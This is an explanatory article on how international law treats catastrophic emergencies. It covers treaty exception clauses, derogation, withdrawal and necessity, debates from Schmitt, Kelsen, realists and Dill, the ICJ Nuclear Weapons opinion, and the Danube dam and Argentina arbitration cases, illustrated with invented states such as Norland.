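# International law in catastrophic emergencies: unilateral exceptions and joint emergency mechanisms

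## What do treaties, emergencies and exception clauses mean in law?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as governing their dealings with one another. Much of it is in treaties, on subjects from tariffs to nuclear weapons. States write most of these rules for ordinary times, but in an emergency such as an epidemic or an attack, a government may want to do something that a treaty forbids. Many treaties therefore contain exception clauses, which permit otherwise forbidden conduct in stated circumstances. Some treaties let a party suspend its duties or withdraw, and general international law excuses certain breaches. In most of these cases, the state facing the emergency makes the first decision by itself. Fewer treaties set up joint procedures, in which a group of states or an international body decides whether an emergency exists and what members may do about it.

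### How a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making, applying and ending treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever the document is called. A protocol or an exchange of notes can therefore be a treaty, but a summit declaration that the signatories never meant to have legal force is not.

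Treaty duties come from consent. A state becomes a party by ratifying the treaty or accepting it in some other recognised way, and a treaty creates no duties for a state that is not a party unless that state agrees to them. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith, a rule called *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). A party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform, so an emergency decree passed by a national parliament does not by itself change what the state owes to other states.

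States also have duties that do not come from treaties. Customary international law, or custom, arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom matters in emergencies because a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty that custom separately imposes on it. In July 2025, for example, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, advised unanimously that the climate treaties impose binding duties on their parties and that custom imposes duties alongside them, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025).

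A few rules, called peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), rank above ordinary treaties and custom. The international community of states as a whole accepts that no departure from them is allowed, and only a later rule of the same rank can change them. *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on codifying international law, lists eight: the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, plus the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. The list is open, but a rule can be added only if a very large and representative majority of states accepts it as peremptory. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and a state cannot rely on any general excuse for breaching one.

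The same limit applies when states act together. Under the Commission's conclusions, a decision of an international organisation that would otherwise bind its members creates no duty to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. A joint emergency body therefore could not order torture, just as a single government could not. But the Commission's list of these norms includes none specifically about dangerous technology. A treaty that limits exports of a hazardous machine is ordinary law, which gives states ways to be released from their obligations.

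### Courts, police and three senses of "bind"

If someone breaks a contract under domestic law, a court with power over both sides can rule on the dispute, and officers can enforce its judgment. States have no such court or officers above them by default. In its Handbook, the International Court of Justice (2019) describes its role as settling disputes that states submit to it. A state must have agreed to this, whether for a single case, through a clause in a particular treaty, or by a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction as compulsory.

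The United Nations counts all 193 of its members as parties to the Court's Statute, but most have made no such declaration. Iceland did so in February 2026 and brought the total to 75, as Karsu reported in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (2026). A declaration works only between two states that have both made one. Seventy-five states form 2,775 pairs, while 193 states form 18,528, so the declarations cover about 15% of the pairs of states that might end up in a dispute. (Clauses in particular treaties add to that figure.)

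Even 15% is an overestimate, because states attach conditions to their declarations. In August 2023 Canada narrowed its declaration and now requires, among other things, six months' written notice before another state sues it. Many emergencies would be over by then. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls the narrowed declaration an effective withdrawal. Germany amended its own declaration in October 2025, while Nicaragua's case against it over Gaza was pending. *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026) interprets that change as a move in a more restrictive direction.

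A case may not proceed if the state it is brought against has not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. In September 2025 Mali filed an application accusing Algeria of aggression over the destruction of a Malian military drone earlier that year. The Court sent the application to Algeria but did not enter it on its list of cases, as the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin Issue 3* (2025) records. Under its rules, the Court will take no further action unless Algeria consents.

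International courts also have no police force to enforce their rulings. The UN Security Council can order coercive measures, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Otherwise, enforcement depends on pressure from other states. States can also put pressure on the courts. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, a court created by treaty that tries individuals rather than states. In *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, the court's president, Akane (2026), told the General Assembly that nine of its eighteen judges were also under sanctions.

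The question "does the treaty still bind?" is therefore ambiguous, because "bind" has three senses. A treaty rule binds in the sense of *validity* if it is still law for the state, so that ignoring it is a breach. It binds in the sense of *review* if someone other than the state has authority to examine whether the state complied. It binds in the sense of *compliance* if the state does what the rule requires.

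A rule can be valid without being open to review by a court, and states often comply with rules that no court can review. The ban on the use of force is valid for Algeria whether or not Algeria ever lets the Court hear Mali's claim. When Canada narrowed its declaration, its treaty duties stayed the same and only the prospect of review shrank. Review does not guarantee compliance, or even much knowledge of it. The Court has ordered some states to report on how they carried out its interim orders, but it published none of those reports until January 2026, when it released twelve from Myanmar, as Völkerrechtsblog describes. States that keep rules without the prospect of review often do so because they want their neighbours to keep the same rules. The familiar complaint that nobody can force a powerful state to obey may well be correct about review and compliance, but it has no bearing on whether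 a rule is valid.

### What makes an emergency catastrophic

"Catastrophe" has no technical meaning in the law of treaties. Catastrophic emergencies differ from ordinary ones in scale, speed, irreversibility and effects across borders, and each of these strains a different part of the law.

Scale matters because the case for setting a treaty duty aside looks strongest when a large part of a population may die or a government may cease to function. The temptation to exaggerate also seems strongest then. Speed causes trouble because legal procedure is slow. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that claims a legal ground for suspending or leaving a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections. The wait can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", but if another party objects, the two sides have twelve months to find a solution before either can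 start the Convention's conciliation procedure.

The usual legal remedies are less effective when harm is irreversible. A court can order a state to stop or to pay compensation, but neither helps much if a pathogen has already escaped. Because effects can cross borders, the states at risk may include some that never joined the treaty, and one state's emergency measure may cause an emergency in another.

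An event need not have all four features to a high degree. A great earthquake is sudden and deadly, but most of the damage may stay inside one country. Climate change affects every country but gives decades of warning. The hardest cases for the law combine speed with irreversible harm abroad, because states have no time to consult and cannot undo a mistake.

### Five ways out

*Looking Back to Learn for the Future* (Kornioti and Nowrot, 2019) summarises a fairly broad scholarly consensus that states write exceptions into treaties because they cannot foresee their future circumstances. They will promise more, or join at all, if they have a lawful way to deviate when things go wrong. Without one, a party in trouble has to choose between breaking the treaty and leaving it. Early examples include the right of self-defence in the 1945 UN Charter and the security exception in the 1947 General Agreement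 on Tariffs and Trade. However, states can abuse exceptions. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, whom Kornioti and Nowrot cite, argues that an overly rigid agreement deters new members and may collapse at the first shock, while an overly flexible one loses its credibility.

An exception clause is one of five ways a state can avoid responsibility for not performing a treaty duty. Derogation is a declared, temporary suspension of some duties under a treaty that stays in force. Suspension, in the wider sense, pauses the operation of the treaty between some or all of its parties. Withdrawal ends a state's participation in the treaty. An excuse leaves the duty in force but relieves the state of responsibility for breaching it.

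| Way out | What happens to the duty | Who decides first | Who can review | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception clause | It does not reach the conduct, so there is no breach | The state that invokes the clause | A court or panel with jurisdiction, if there is one | When the clause's conditions no longer hold |
| Derogation | Some duties pause; the rest continue | The state, by declaration to the other parties | The treaty's supervisory body or court, if it has one | On the declared date or when the emergency ends |
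| Suspension | The treaty pauses between the parties concerned | All the parties by consent, some of them by a side agreement, or one party that claims a legal ground | The other parties, by objecting; then conciliation or a court | When the agreed period runs out or the ground disappears |
| Withdrawal | It ends for the future, once any notice period has run | The departing state | A court or panel with jurisdiction, mostly on whether the state met the conditions for leaving | Never, unless the state rejoins |
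| Excuse for a breach | It stays in force, but the state is not responsible for the breach | The acting state, which must later prove its case | A court with jurisdiction; failing that, the injured states can only protest or retaliate | As soon as the excusing circumstances pass |

An invented treaty shows how the five differ. Thirty states each agree to export no more than 50 high-speed DNA synthesisers a year, because the machines could help someone build a dangerous virus. They also agree to register every machine. Then an epidemic breaks out, and one party, Norland, wants to send 400 machines within a week to a neighbouring party whose laboratories need them for vaccine work.

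Suppose first that the treaty has an exception clause for exports "necessary to protect life in a public health emergency". If the shipment fits those words, Norland breaks no rule. If other parties think 50 machines would have been enough, a panel with jurisdiction can settle the point. If the clause instead covers exports "which the party considers necessary", it is a self-judging clause, which leaves the invoking state to decide, wholly or partly, whether the conditions hold. Lawyers argued for decades over how far anyone else could review a decision made under such wording. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could review the use of the security exception in trade law.

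Under a derogation clause, Norland would instead declare an emergency, inform the other 29 parties and suspend its export cap for perhaps ninety days. If the treaty allows derogation only from the cap, Norland must still register every machine it ships.

Without such a clause, Norland could ask for a suspension, which all thirty parties can agree to at any time. Norland and its neighbour might also try to suspend the cap between themselves, but the Vienna Convention allows this only if the treaty permits it or, where the treaty is silent, if the other parties keep their rights and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's purpose. A deal to move 400 machines would probably fail, since the cap exists to protect all thirty parties.

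Withdrawal is too slow. If the treaty requires six months' notice, the cap still applies during those months. A shipment in the first week would breach the treaty, and Norland would remain responsible for that breach after leaving. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Norland may have no right to leave. The Vienna Convention then allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it requires at least twelve months' notice.

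Finally, Norland might ship the machines anyway and plead necessity, the customary rule that can excuse a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The cap would still bind Norland, which would have to comply fully again once the peril had passed and might also owe compensation for losses it caused. *Stability and Change in Times of Fragmentation* (2012) argues that necessity and the other general rules on changed circumstances accommodate change poorly, and that clauses fitted to each kind of treaty matter more. In practice, the other 28 parties may also fear a home-made virus more than the epidemic, and if no court has jurisdiction, nobody can rule on which danger should have come first.

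## Does law still apply when a state's survival is at stake?

All five ways out are legal rules. A state that pleads necessity or relies on an exception clause accepts that law still applies, and argues about what it permits. Some writers, including the German jurist Carl Schmitt in the 1920s, have argued that no legal rule can govern an emergency in which a state may perish. Realist scholars of international relations instead predict that no state will keep the rules, whatever they are, at the cost of its own survival. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice considered perhaps the hardest example, a nuclear strike by a state facing destruction, and left the question partly open.

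### Schmitt on the exception

Schmitt wrote his main works on emergencies in Germany's Weimar Republic, and in the 1930s he became a leading legal voice of the Nazi regime. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of exception, by which he meant an emergency so extreme that it suspends the whole legal order. Brännström discusses this definition in *Carl Schmitt's definition of sovereignty as authorized leadership*.

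Criddle and Fox-Decent, in *Human Rights, Emergencies, and the Rule of Law*, restate his reasoning before they attack it. With the intermediate steps spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A legal order consists of general rules and the decisions of public authorities, and of nothing else.
2. General rules cannot anticipate every emergency, or the measures that each one will require.
3. In an extreme emergency, therefore, no rule settles whether the emergency exists or what the state may do about it.
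4. Someone has to decide these things, or the state may perish and its laws with it.
5. Whoever decides is free of legal rules in doing so, and is therefore the sovereign.

In passages that Scheuerman quotes in *Die Globalisierung von Carl Schmitt?*, Schmitt wrote that the decision becomes "absolute" and that the state's existence is undoubtedly superior to the validity of the legal norm.

The argument is weakest where it infers from limited foresight that no rule can apply. Even if legislators cannot predict which measures an emergency will require, they can still ban some, such as torture, in every emergency. They can also settle in advance who can authorize emergency measures, by what vote and for how many days. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution did part of this by letting the president take the measures needed to restore public order and suspend certain listed rights.

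The constitutional lawyer Anna-Bettina Kaiser uses Article 48 of the Weimar constitution against Schmitt in a collection of essays, *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025). "State of exception" was then the ordinary German name for the use of that article, which left most of the legal order in place. She argues that Schmitt's conclusion follows only because he redefined the term to mean a total catastrophe, such as the destruction of a country in a nuclear attack. This is a good reply to anyone who cites Schmitt on Covid-19, but Kaiser concedes that he would be right if the catastrophe were total. Even then, only one country's legal order would collapse, and the treaties between the other states would remain in force.

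Kaiser names Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, as Schmitt's main target. Modern constitutions name no bearer of sovereign authority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* describes how legal theorists had often tried to do without the concept of sovereignty. Kelsen held that legal authority comes only from legal rules. In his example, a tax official and a robber may both order someone to hand over money, but a legal rule empowers only the official. Likewise, a president who declares an emergency has legal authority only because rules create the office and give its decrees legal effect. Kelsen applied this to states too, arguing that international law determines which governments count as governments of states and what powers they have. He therefore saw sovereignty as a set of powers that law confers and can limit.

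Schmitt's defenders can reply that the chain of authorising rules must end somewhere. Kelsen agreed, and ended it with a "basic norm" that lawyers assume to be valid although no legislature enacted it. He also accepted that legal science alone cannot prove that international law ranks above national law. A rule can also grant too much power. Friedrich Ebert, the first Weimar president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times by 1923, and Kaiser thinks the republic might have collapsed without it. Within about a decade, President Hindenburg was using the same article to destroy the republic, and Hitler then misused it to establish a dictatorship within weeks.

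Criddle and Fox-Decent reject the claim that law consists only of rules and decisions. It also contains principles, they argue, and a principle can guide conduct in circumstances that nobody foresaw. They derive theirs from an analogy with trusteeship. A state holds its power on behalf of everyone subject to it, citizens and foreigners alike, so it must never treat them merely as means or subject them to arbitrary power. In an emergency it may restrict freedom of movement, say, but only if this is strictly necessary to secure everyone's equal freedom. It may never torture, because torture could not serve that purpose. (Human rights treaties contain a similar test for derogation.)

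A trustee who alone judges whether the trust is in danger would have much the same freedom as Schmitt's sovereign, so under the theory someone else must check that judgement. Criddle and Fox-Decent therefore want governments to announce and justify their emergency measures publicly, and courts to defer less to governments.

### The realist argument

Realists argue, without relying on a theory of law, that states can't count on any higher authority to rescue them if they are attacked. Dill's *Threats to State Survival as Emergencies in International Law* quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer's version of this argument, which is that a state in trouble can't dial 911. Each state must therefore look after its own safety, and one that has to choose between a legal duty and survival will choose survival. Realists infer that it is irrational to make legal agreements about security, since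 states will break them when it suits their interests, and certainly when their existence is in danger.

This argument is about whether states would obey the law, which is a separate question from whether the law still binds them. It seems plausible as a prediction about the extreme case, but the inference about making agreements is weaker. Much of what security treaties regulate, such as inspections and advance notice of military exercises, never puts a party's existence at stake. A state can gain from decades of compliance even if it expects the treaty to fail in a war for survival. Dill also points out that all 193 UN members have ratified the UN Charter, which ostensibly restricts their right of self-defence. A realist can answer that they ratified it because they expected nobody to hold them to it in a crisis.

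### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Twenty-eight states filed written statements. The Court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which gives the Assembly legal advice and does not decide a dispute between states.

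The judges found unanimously that no treaty or custom specifically authorises the use of nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that none comprehensively bans it. (A treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.) The judges also agreed unanimously that any use would have to meet the Charter's conditions for self-defence and comply with humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought. Humanitarian law forbids attacking civilians, using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and causing combatants unnecessary suffering.

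Nuclear weapons are newer than most of these rules, but no state argued that this exempted them. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all told the Court that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against Schmitt, because these governments had the most reason to say that law stops applying when national survival is at stake. But what a government tells a court may be a poor guide to what it would do in a war.

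The United Kingdom argued that some nuclear strikes, such as a low-yield strike on warships on the high seas, might kill few civilians. The Court answered that no state defending such limited uses had specified the circumstances that would justify them, or addressed whether they would tend to escalate. It thought the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but it could not conclude with certainty that every use would breach that law. It also took account of every state's "fundamental right" to survival and the long practice of deterrence.

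In the disputed paragraph of its conclusions, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict. However, it could not conclude definitively whether their threat or use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, with the very survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried the paragraph with his casting vote.

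A United Nations summary with the same title, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), shows that the seven opponents had incompatible reasons. Gilbert Guillaume thought that international law cannot deprive a state of nuclear weapons if they are its last means of survival. He reasoned that where the law is silent, states remain free to act as they think fit. Stephen Schwebel considered nuclear threats lawful in some circumstances, citing one that may have deterred Iraq from using chemical and biological weapons in the Gulf War. He complained that after months of appraising the law, the Court had found that there was none on the supreme issue of the age.

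Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought every use of nuclear weapons was unlawful, and Koroma warned that the paragraph let states inclined to use them judge for themselves whether doing so was lawful. Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the Court could have given a definite answer one way or the other. Rosalyn Higgins called the failure to give one unnecessary and wrong in law, and Shigeru Oda would have declined the whole request.

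The judges who voted for the paragraph also interpreted it differently. Bedjaoui insisted that it merely recorded an uncertainty and that even extreme self-defence could not release a state from the "intransgressible" rules of humanitarian law. Vladlen Vereshchetin thought that a court giving advice should not fill a gap in the law. Carl-August Fleischhauer wanted to go further. He gave humanitarian law and the right of self-defence equal rank, and concluded that a state whose existence was in danger could lawfully use nuclear weapons as a last resort. Because the response would still have to be proportionate, he considered the room for lawful use extremely narrow.

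Guillaume came closest to Schmitt. He inferred from the law's silence that states were free to act, but that inference holds only if the law really is silent. The Court had held unanimously that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. It could not determine whether that law forbids every use of them, but uncertainty about what a rule forbids does not mean that no rule exists.

### Dill's two emergencies

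Janina Dill, a scholar of international relations at Oxford, addresses the same uncertainty by comparing international law with two simplified models of domestic law. In a "subject emergency", one member of a community attacks another. The law lets the victim use force, but within absolute limits. For example, the victim may not kill fifty innocent bystanders, even if there is no other way to survive. A court can later review what the victim did.

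For Dill, a "community emergency" requires an armed threat to the lives of many members of a community and to its cultural, political and legal character. Britain and France faced one in 1940, and Ukraine faces one now. In this model, the government decides what survival requires, and courts do not routinely review its decision. The justification is that a legal system ends with its community, so temporarily suspending the law may preserve the rule of law in the long run. Emergency measures are therefore legitimate only if they aim at a return to law.

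Kelsen's theory would allow a rule that authorises the government to do whatever it takes. Dill argues that such a rule would be the opposite of the rule of law, because it could neither guide the government nor settle disputes about what the government had done.

She finds that international law mixes the two models. A state may use force in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and in several cases the Court has reviewed whether one occurred. Humanitarian law forbids direct attacks on civilians, however desperate the defender is. Both limits are absolute, but on three other points the law in practice leaves the decision to the attacked state.

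The UN Charter does not specify the legitimate aims of self-defence. Many scholars would limit them to halting and repelling the attack, but they disagree about what that means, and states often fight for a new political settlement that they think will remove the threat. The International Court of Justice affirms in general terms that a defensive war as a whole must be proportionate, but it has seldom explained what this rules out in a particular case. The Charter describes self-defence as a right that lasts until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, but in practice a defender stops fighting when it judges the threat gone or when it loses.

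Dill attributes all three retreats to the lack of reliable enforcement. She argues that a legal order that cannot rescue a state loses authority if it makes demands that every threatened state will defy, so courts and scholars prefer interpretations that states might accept. Much of her evidence consists of state practice and questions that courts did not ask. She stresses that the retreats are not formal suspensions of the law. Another lawyer could read the same evidence to mean that the legal limits remain valid but compliance with them goes unreviewed.

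For Dill, international law depends on the survival of the international community, not of the states at war, so whether the law *should* make these concessions depends on that too. She defends letting the attacked state choose its aims and decide when to stop. Letting it decide when to stop may prolong the war without spreading it, and although over-ambitious aims could draw in other states, a limit on means would be enough to prevent that. She does not defend letting the attacked state judge proportionality, because its choice of means could spread the war, and no central authority could reliably contain the result. Instead, she would weigh the expected harm to other states against the value of the defender's aims. Even a state's survival would not justify a threat to the whole community, and nuclear weapons would fail the test. Dill acknowledges that this is not established law.

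The proposal is in tension with her explanation. If international law loses authority when it demands what threatened states will refuse, then asking a state to accept its own destruction for the sake of others should damage that authority most. Dill answers that no limit can be accepted or enforced until the law clearly sets it, whatever the initial chances of compliance. That seems a reasonable bet for nuclear escalation, since other states would have strong reasons of their own to enforce the limit.

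### One state in danger, or all of them

Two hypothetical cases show how these positions differ. In the first, a larger neighbour invades Norland, whose government will fall within days unless it uses a nuclear weapon on the invading army, which is close to a city. In the second, Norland's government believes that a laboratory in another country, Sudmark, is about to accidentally release an engineered virus that could kill most people in the world. Norland wants to bomb the laboratory, but Sudmark denies that the virus exists.

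| Position | Invasion of Norland | Virus that threatens all states |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | Norland decides, and no rule limits the strike | Norland and Sudmark each decide, and neither decision settles the matter |
| Realists | Norland will strike if it expects this to save it | Norland may bomb the laboratory, but joint rules might protect it better |
| International Court of Justice | Generally unlawful, with no definite answer if survival is at stake | The open question concerned self-defence, not accidents |
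| Dill | Norland may choose its aims and when to stop, but should not risk a wider war | The survival of all states comes first, though her model covers only armed threats |
| Kelsen | Norland has the powers of self-defence that law confers | Norland has no power over the laboratory unless a rule confers it |
| Criddle and Fox-Decent | Norland may restrict some rights if strictly necessary, and may never torture | The same limits apply at home; their article leaves conduct abroad for later work |

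Schmitt's theory handles the virus case worst. A single authority within a state can at least end an argument by deciding it, but between states his theory gives no reason to prefer Norland's decision to Sudmark's. He also would not have accepted humanity as the community in danger. He thought that people who invoke humanity are out to deceive, as Christian Neumeier recounts in his chapter of the collection by Kumm and colleagues. This suspicion has some basis, since Scheuerman observes that powerful actors have a disproportionate say in which problems count as global emergencies. But Neumeier objects that Schmitt had no way to tell a justified universal rule from an abused one.

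The virus changes the realist argument because, if no state can protect itself alone, a treaty that opened every such laboratory to inspectors would serve Norland's survival, and breaking it could put Norland in danger. Some states might still cheat, hoping that the others would bear the burden.

A nuclear strike against an invader can also threaten everyone if it starts a wider nuclear war. Fleischhauer, whom Dill quotes, held that international law may not demand a state's "suicide". Weeramantry, according to the United Nations summary, thought that a rule permitting an act that could destroy civilisation belonged in a suicide club. Bedjaoui also thought it very rash to put a state's survival above humanity's. Fleischhauer's argument is strongest when the defence endangers only the attacker, and Weeramantry's is strongest when it endangers everyone.

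Self-defence would also give Norland no right to bomb, even if its government were correct about the virus, because a laboratory accident is not an attack. Dill thinks the armed-attack threshold is unlikely to stop a state from lawfully defending its survival against an armed threat, because a threat grave enough to destroy the state would almost certainly count as an armed attack. Her reasoning about the survival of the international community could extend to the virus, but it does not identify who may decide that the danger is real. Norland might be wrong, and its bombs might start a war or release the virus. The Security Council could authorise the strike if no permanent member vetoed it. Without that authority, Norland would have to break the law and hope that other states excused it.

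## When does general international law excuse a breach?

Under general international law, a state can plead a few excuses for breaking a duty, even if its treaty has no exception clause. The International Law Commission collected them in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures (retaliation for an earlier breach) depend on what the injured state did first. Force majeure, distress and necessity don't depend on that state's conduct, so they can excuse harm to a state that did nothing wrong. Necessity matters most in a catastrophe because it covers a government that could have obeyed the law but chose not to for the sake of its whole population.

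### The conditions of necessity

Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. An essential interest is at stake.
2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest.
3. The breach is the only way to safeguard it.
4. The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
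5. The duty itself does not rule out a plea of necessity.
6. The state did not contribute to the situation.

An essential interest can be less than national survival. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in part of the high seas because hunters were about to wipe out the herd, and the Commission's commentary on the Articles counts this as a case of necessity.

The evidence reasonably available at the time must establish that the peril is real. Fear of a possible danger is not enough, but some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea.

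The "only way" test is harsh because any lawful alternative defeats the plea, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. Alternatives include cooperation with other states. Norland, the invented state that shipped 400 DNA synthesisers abroad in breach of its treaty, would find its plea failed if it could have got the other parties to agree in time. Britain came closer to passing the test in 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards Cornwall. The government tried other remedies, then bombed the wreck to burn the oil. No state protested, but Britain gave no legal justification, which makes the incident weaker evidence about the law. States later concluded a convention for such cases.

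The fourth condition requires weighing the acting state's interest against everyone else's, on a reasonable assessment and not just from that state's point of view. The fifth rules out the plea if states wrote the treaty for the very emergency in question. If the synthesiser cap existed to keep the machines under control during epidemics, Norland could hardly plead an epidemic. A state also loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the crisis, but not if its contribution was peripheral.

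Under Article 26, no excuse covers a breach of a peremptory norm. When German troops entered Belgium in 1914, the German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. That plea would fail today, since the ban on aggression is peremptory. Norland planned to bomb a laboratory in Sudmark because it believed a deadly virus was about to escape from it. If the bombing amounted to aggression, necessity could not excuse it either. Even if it did not, Norland could not plead necessity under Article 25 because, according to the commentary, the rules on the use of force already settle what states may do out of necessity.

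Under Article 27, a state must comply again to the extent that its excuse no longer applies, and it may still owe compensation for losses caused by its breach. The commentary argues that without compensation, a state could make an innocent neighbour bear the losses from its emergency. It leaves the states concerned to agree on when compensation is due and how much.

### Force majeure, distress and changed circumstances

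The *Rainbow Warrior* dispute shows how force majeure differs from distress. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship in a New Zealand harbour. France later agreed to keep two of them, Major Mafart and Captain Prieur, on the Pacific island of Hao for three years. It took both home early, Mafart for medical treatment and Prieur because she was pregnant and her father was dying.

France pleaded force majeure, which requires absolute and material impossibility. The arbitrators rejected the plea because keeping the officers on Hao was only difficult. France also pleaded distress, which excuses a state's agent who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. A majority of the tribunal accepted this plea for Mafart's removal, but the tribunal did not accept it for France's failure to send him back once he had recovered. It also rejected the plea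 for Prieur, whose life was never in danger.

A fundamental change of circumstances can allow a state to end or leave a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, must affect circumstances that were an essential basis of their consent, and must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot invoke this rule to leave a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change.

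| Plea | What the state must show | Could it have complied? | What happens to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force majeure | An irresistible force or unforeseen event made compliance materially impossible | No | It stays in force |
| Distress | An agent had no other reasonable way to save their own life or lives in their care | Yes, but at the risk of those lives | It stays in force |
| Necessity | The six conditions of Article 25 | Yes, at the cost of an essential interest | It stays in force |
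| Fundamental change | An unforeseen change removed an essential basis of consent and transformed the remaining duties | Usually | The state may end, leave or suspend it |

### Hungary and the Danube dams

As late as 1990, the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal called the Commission's draft article on necessity "controversial". The International Court of Justice largely settled necessity's legal status in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). It held that necessity is part of customary law, as are the draft article's conditions, which closely resemble those of Article 25. It added that a state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met those conditions.

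Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. The power plant at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, would release water in two daily surges to meet peak demand for electricity. A second dam at Nagymaros, downstream in Hungary, would even out the surges. By the spring of 1989 the Gabčíkovo dam was 85% complete, while work on the Nagymaros dam had barely started. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros that May and abandoned it in October. It also stopped preparing to close the riverbed at Dunakiliti, a step needed for the Gabčíkovo plant's reservoir.

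Hungary pleaded "ecological necessity". It predicted that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Around Gabčíkovo, it expected the old Danube to lose almost all its flow and the groundwater to fall across most of the Szigetköz plain, which would wipe out the local river wildlife.

The judges readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but the plea failed on three other conditions:

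- **Peril.** Hungary had kept asking for more studies because it was uncertain about the effects. In June 1989 a committee of its own Academy of Sciences called the risk unacceptable but could not say that harm was certain. The Court held that uncertainty alone, however serious, cannot establish a peril. A distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is already certain and inevitable.
- **Only way.** Hungary could have tipped gravel into the river to replace the eroded bed, and purified river water for Budapest. It did not matter that purification would have cost more.
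- **Contribution.** In February 1989 Hungary had agreed to speed the project up by fifteen months, and three months later it suspended the work. The Court concluded that Hungary had helped bring about whatever necessity there was.

The Court never decided whose scientists were right, and it did not need to assess how badly Hungary had harmed Czechoslovakia's interests. Its approach leaves little room for precaution, because a government that suspects a slow disaster has to wait until the disaster is nearly certain or find a lawful way to reduce the risk. In this case that was perhaps less unfair than it sounds, since the treaty let the two countries adjust the project by negotiation and talks were under way.

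Czechoslovakia responded by building a dam on its own territory, which diverted 80 to 90% of the Danube in October 1992. The Court found this unlawful too. Hungary had meanwhile declared the treaty over, again citing necessity, along with a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that communism had collapsed, the project looked less profitable, and environmental knowledge and law had advanced. The Court replied that the political system had not been an essential basis of a treaty about electricity, floods and shipping, and that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Necessity can never end a treaty, but can at most leave it dormant until the necessity passes.

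### Argentina's crisis before three tribunals

In the 1990s, when the law fixed the peso at one US dollar, Argentina sold its gas utilities to private investors and let them calculate tariffs in dollars. The economy then collapsed. According to Quimbee's case brief, *LG&E Energy Corporation, et al. v. Argentine Republic*, the central bank lost 40% of its reserves in a single quarter, unemployment stood at 25%, and rioting led to a curfew. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the dollar peg and converted the tariffs into pesos, which soon lost most of their value.

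American investors sued Argentina under its 1991 investment treaty with the United States. Argentina pleaded necessity under customary international law. It also relied on Article XI of the treaty, which makes an exception for measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests.

| Case | Decision | Was Argentina excused? | Sum awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | May 2005 | No | $133.2 million |
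| LG&E | October 2006, with damages in July 2007 | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | More than $50 million, for breaches outside that period |
| Continental Casualty | September 2008 | Yes, for most of the claims | $2.8 million |

CMS, a Michigan company, owned shares in a gas pipeline operator called TGN. According to IISD's case summary, *CMS v. Argentina*, the tribunal also gave Argentina the option of buying those shares for a further $2.148 million. LG&E had invested in gas distribution and complained about much the same measures. Francisco Rezek was an arbitrator on both tribunals and had been a judge in the Danube case.

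The tribunals disagreed about how severe the crisis was. The CMS tribunal thought it was severe but fell short of total economic and social collapse, whereas the LG&E tribunal thought the state itself had been close to collapse. They also disagreed about whether Argentina had alternatives. The CMS tribunal noted that other economic policies had been available, so the emergency law was not the only way to respond. The LG&E tribunal accepted that the government could have drafted its recovery plan differently, but held that it needed some across-the-board plan.

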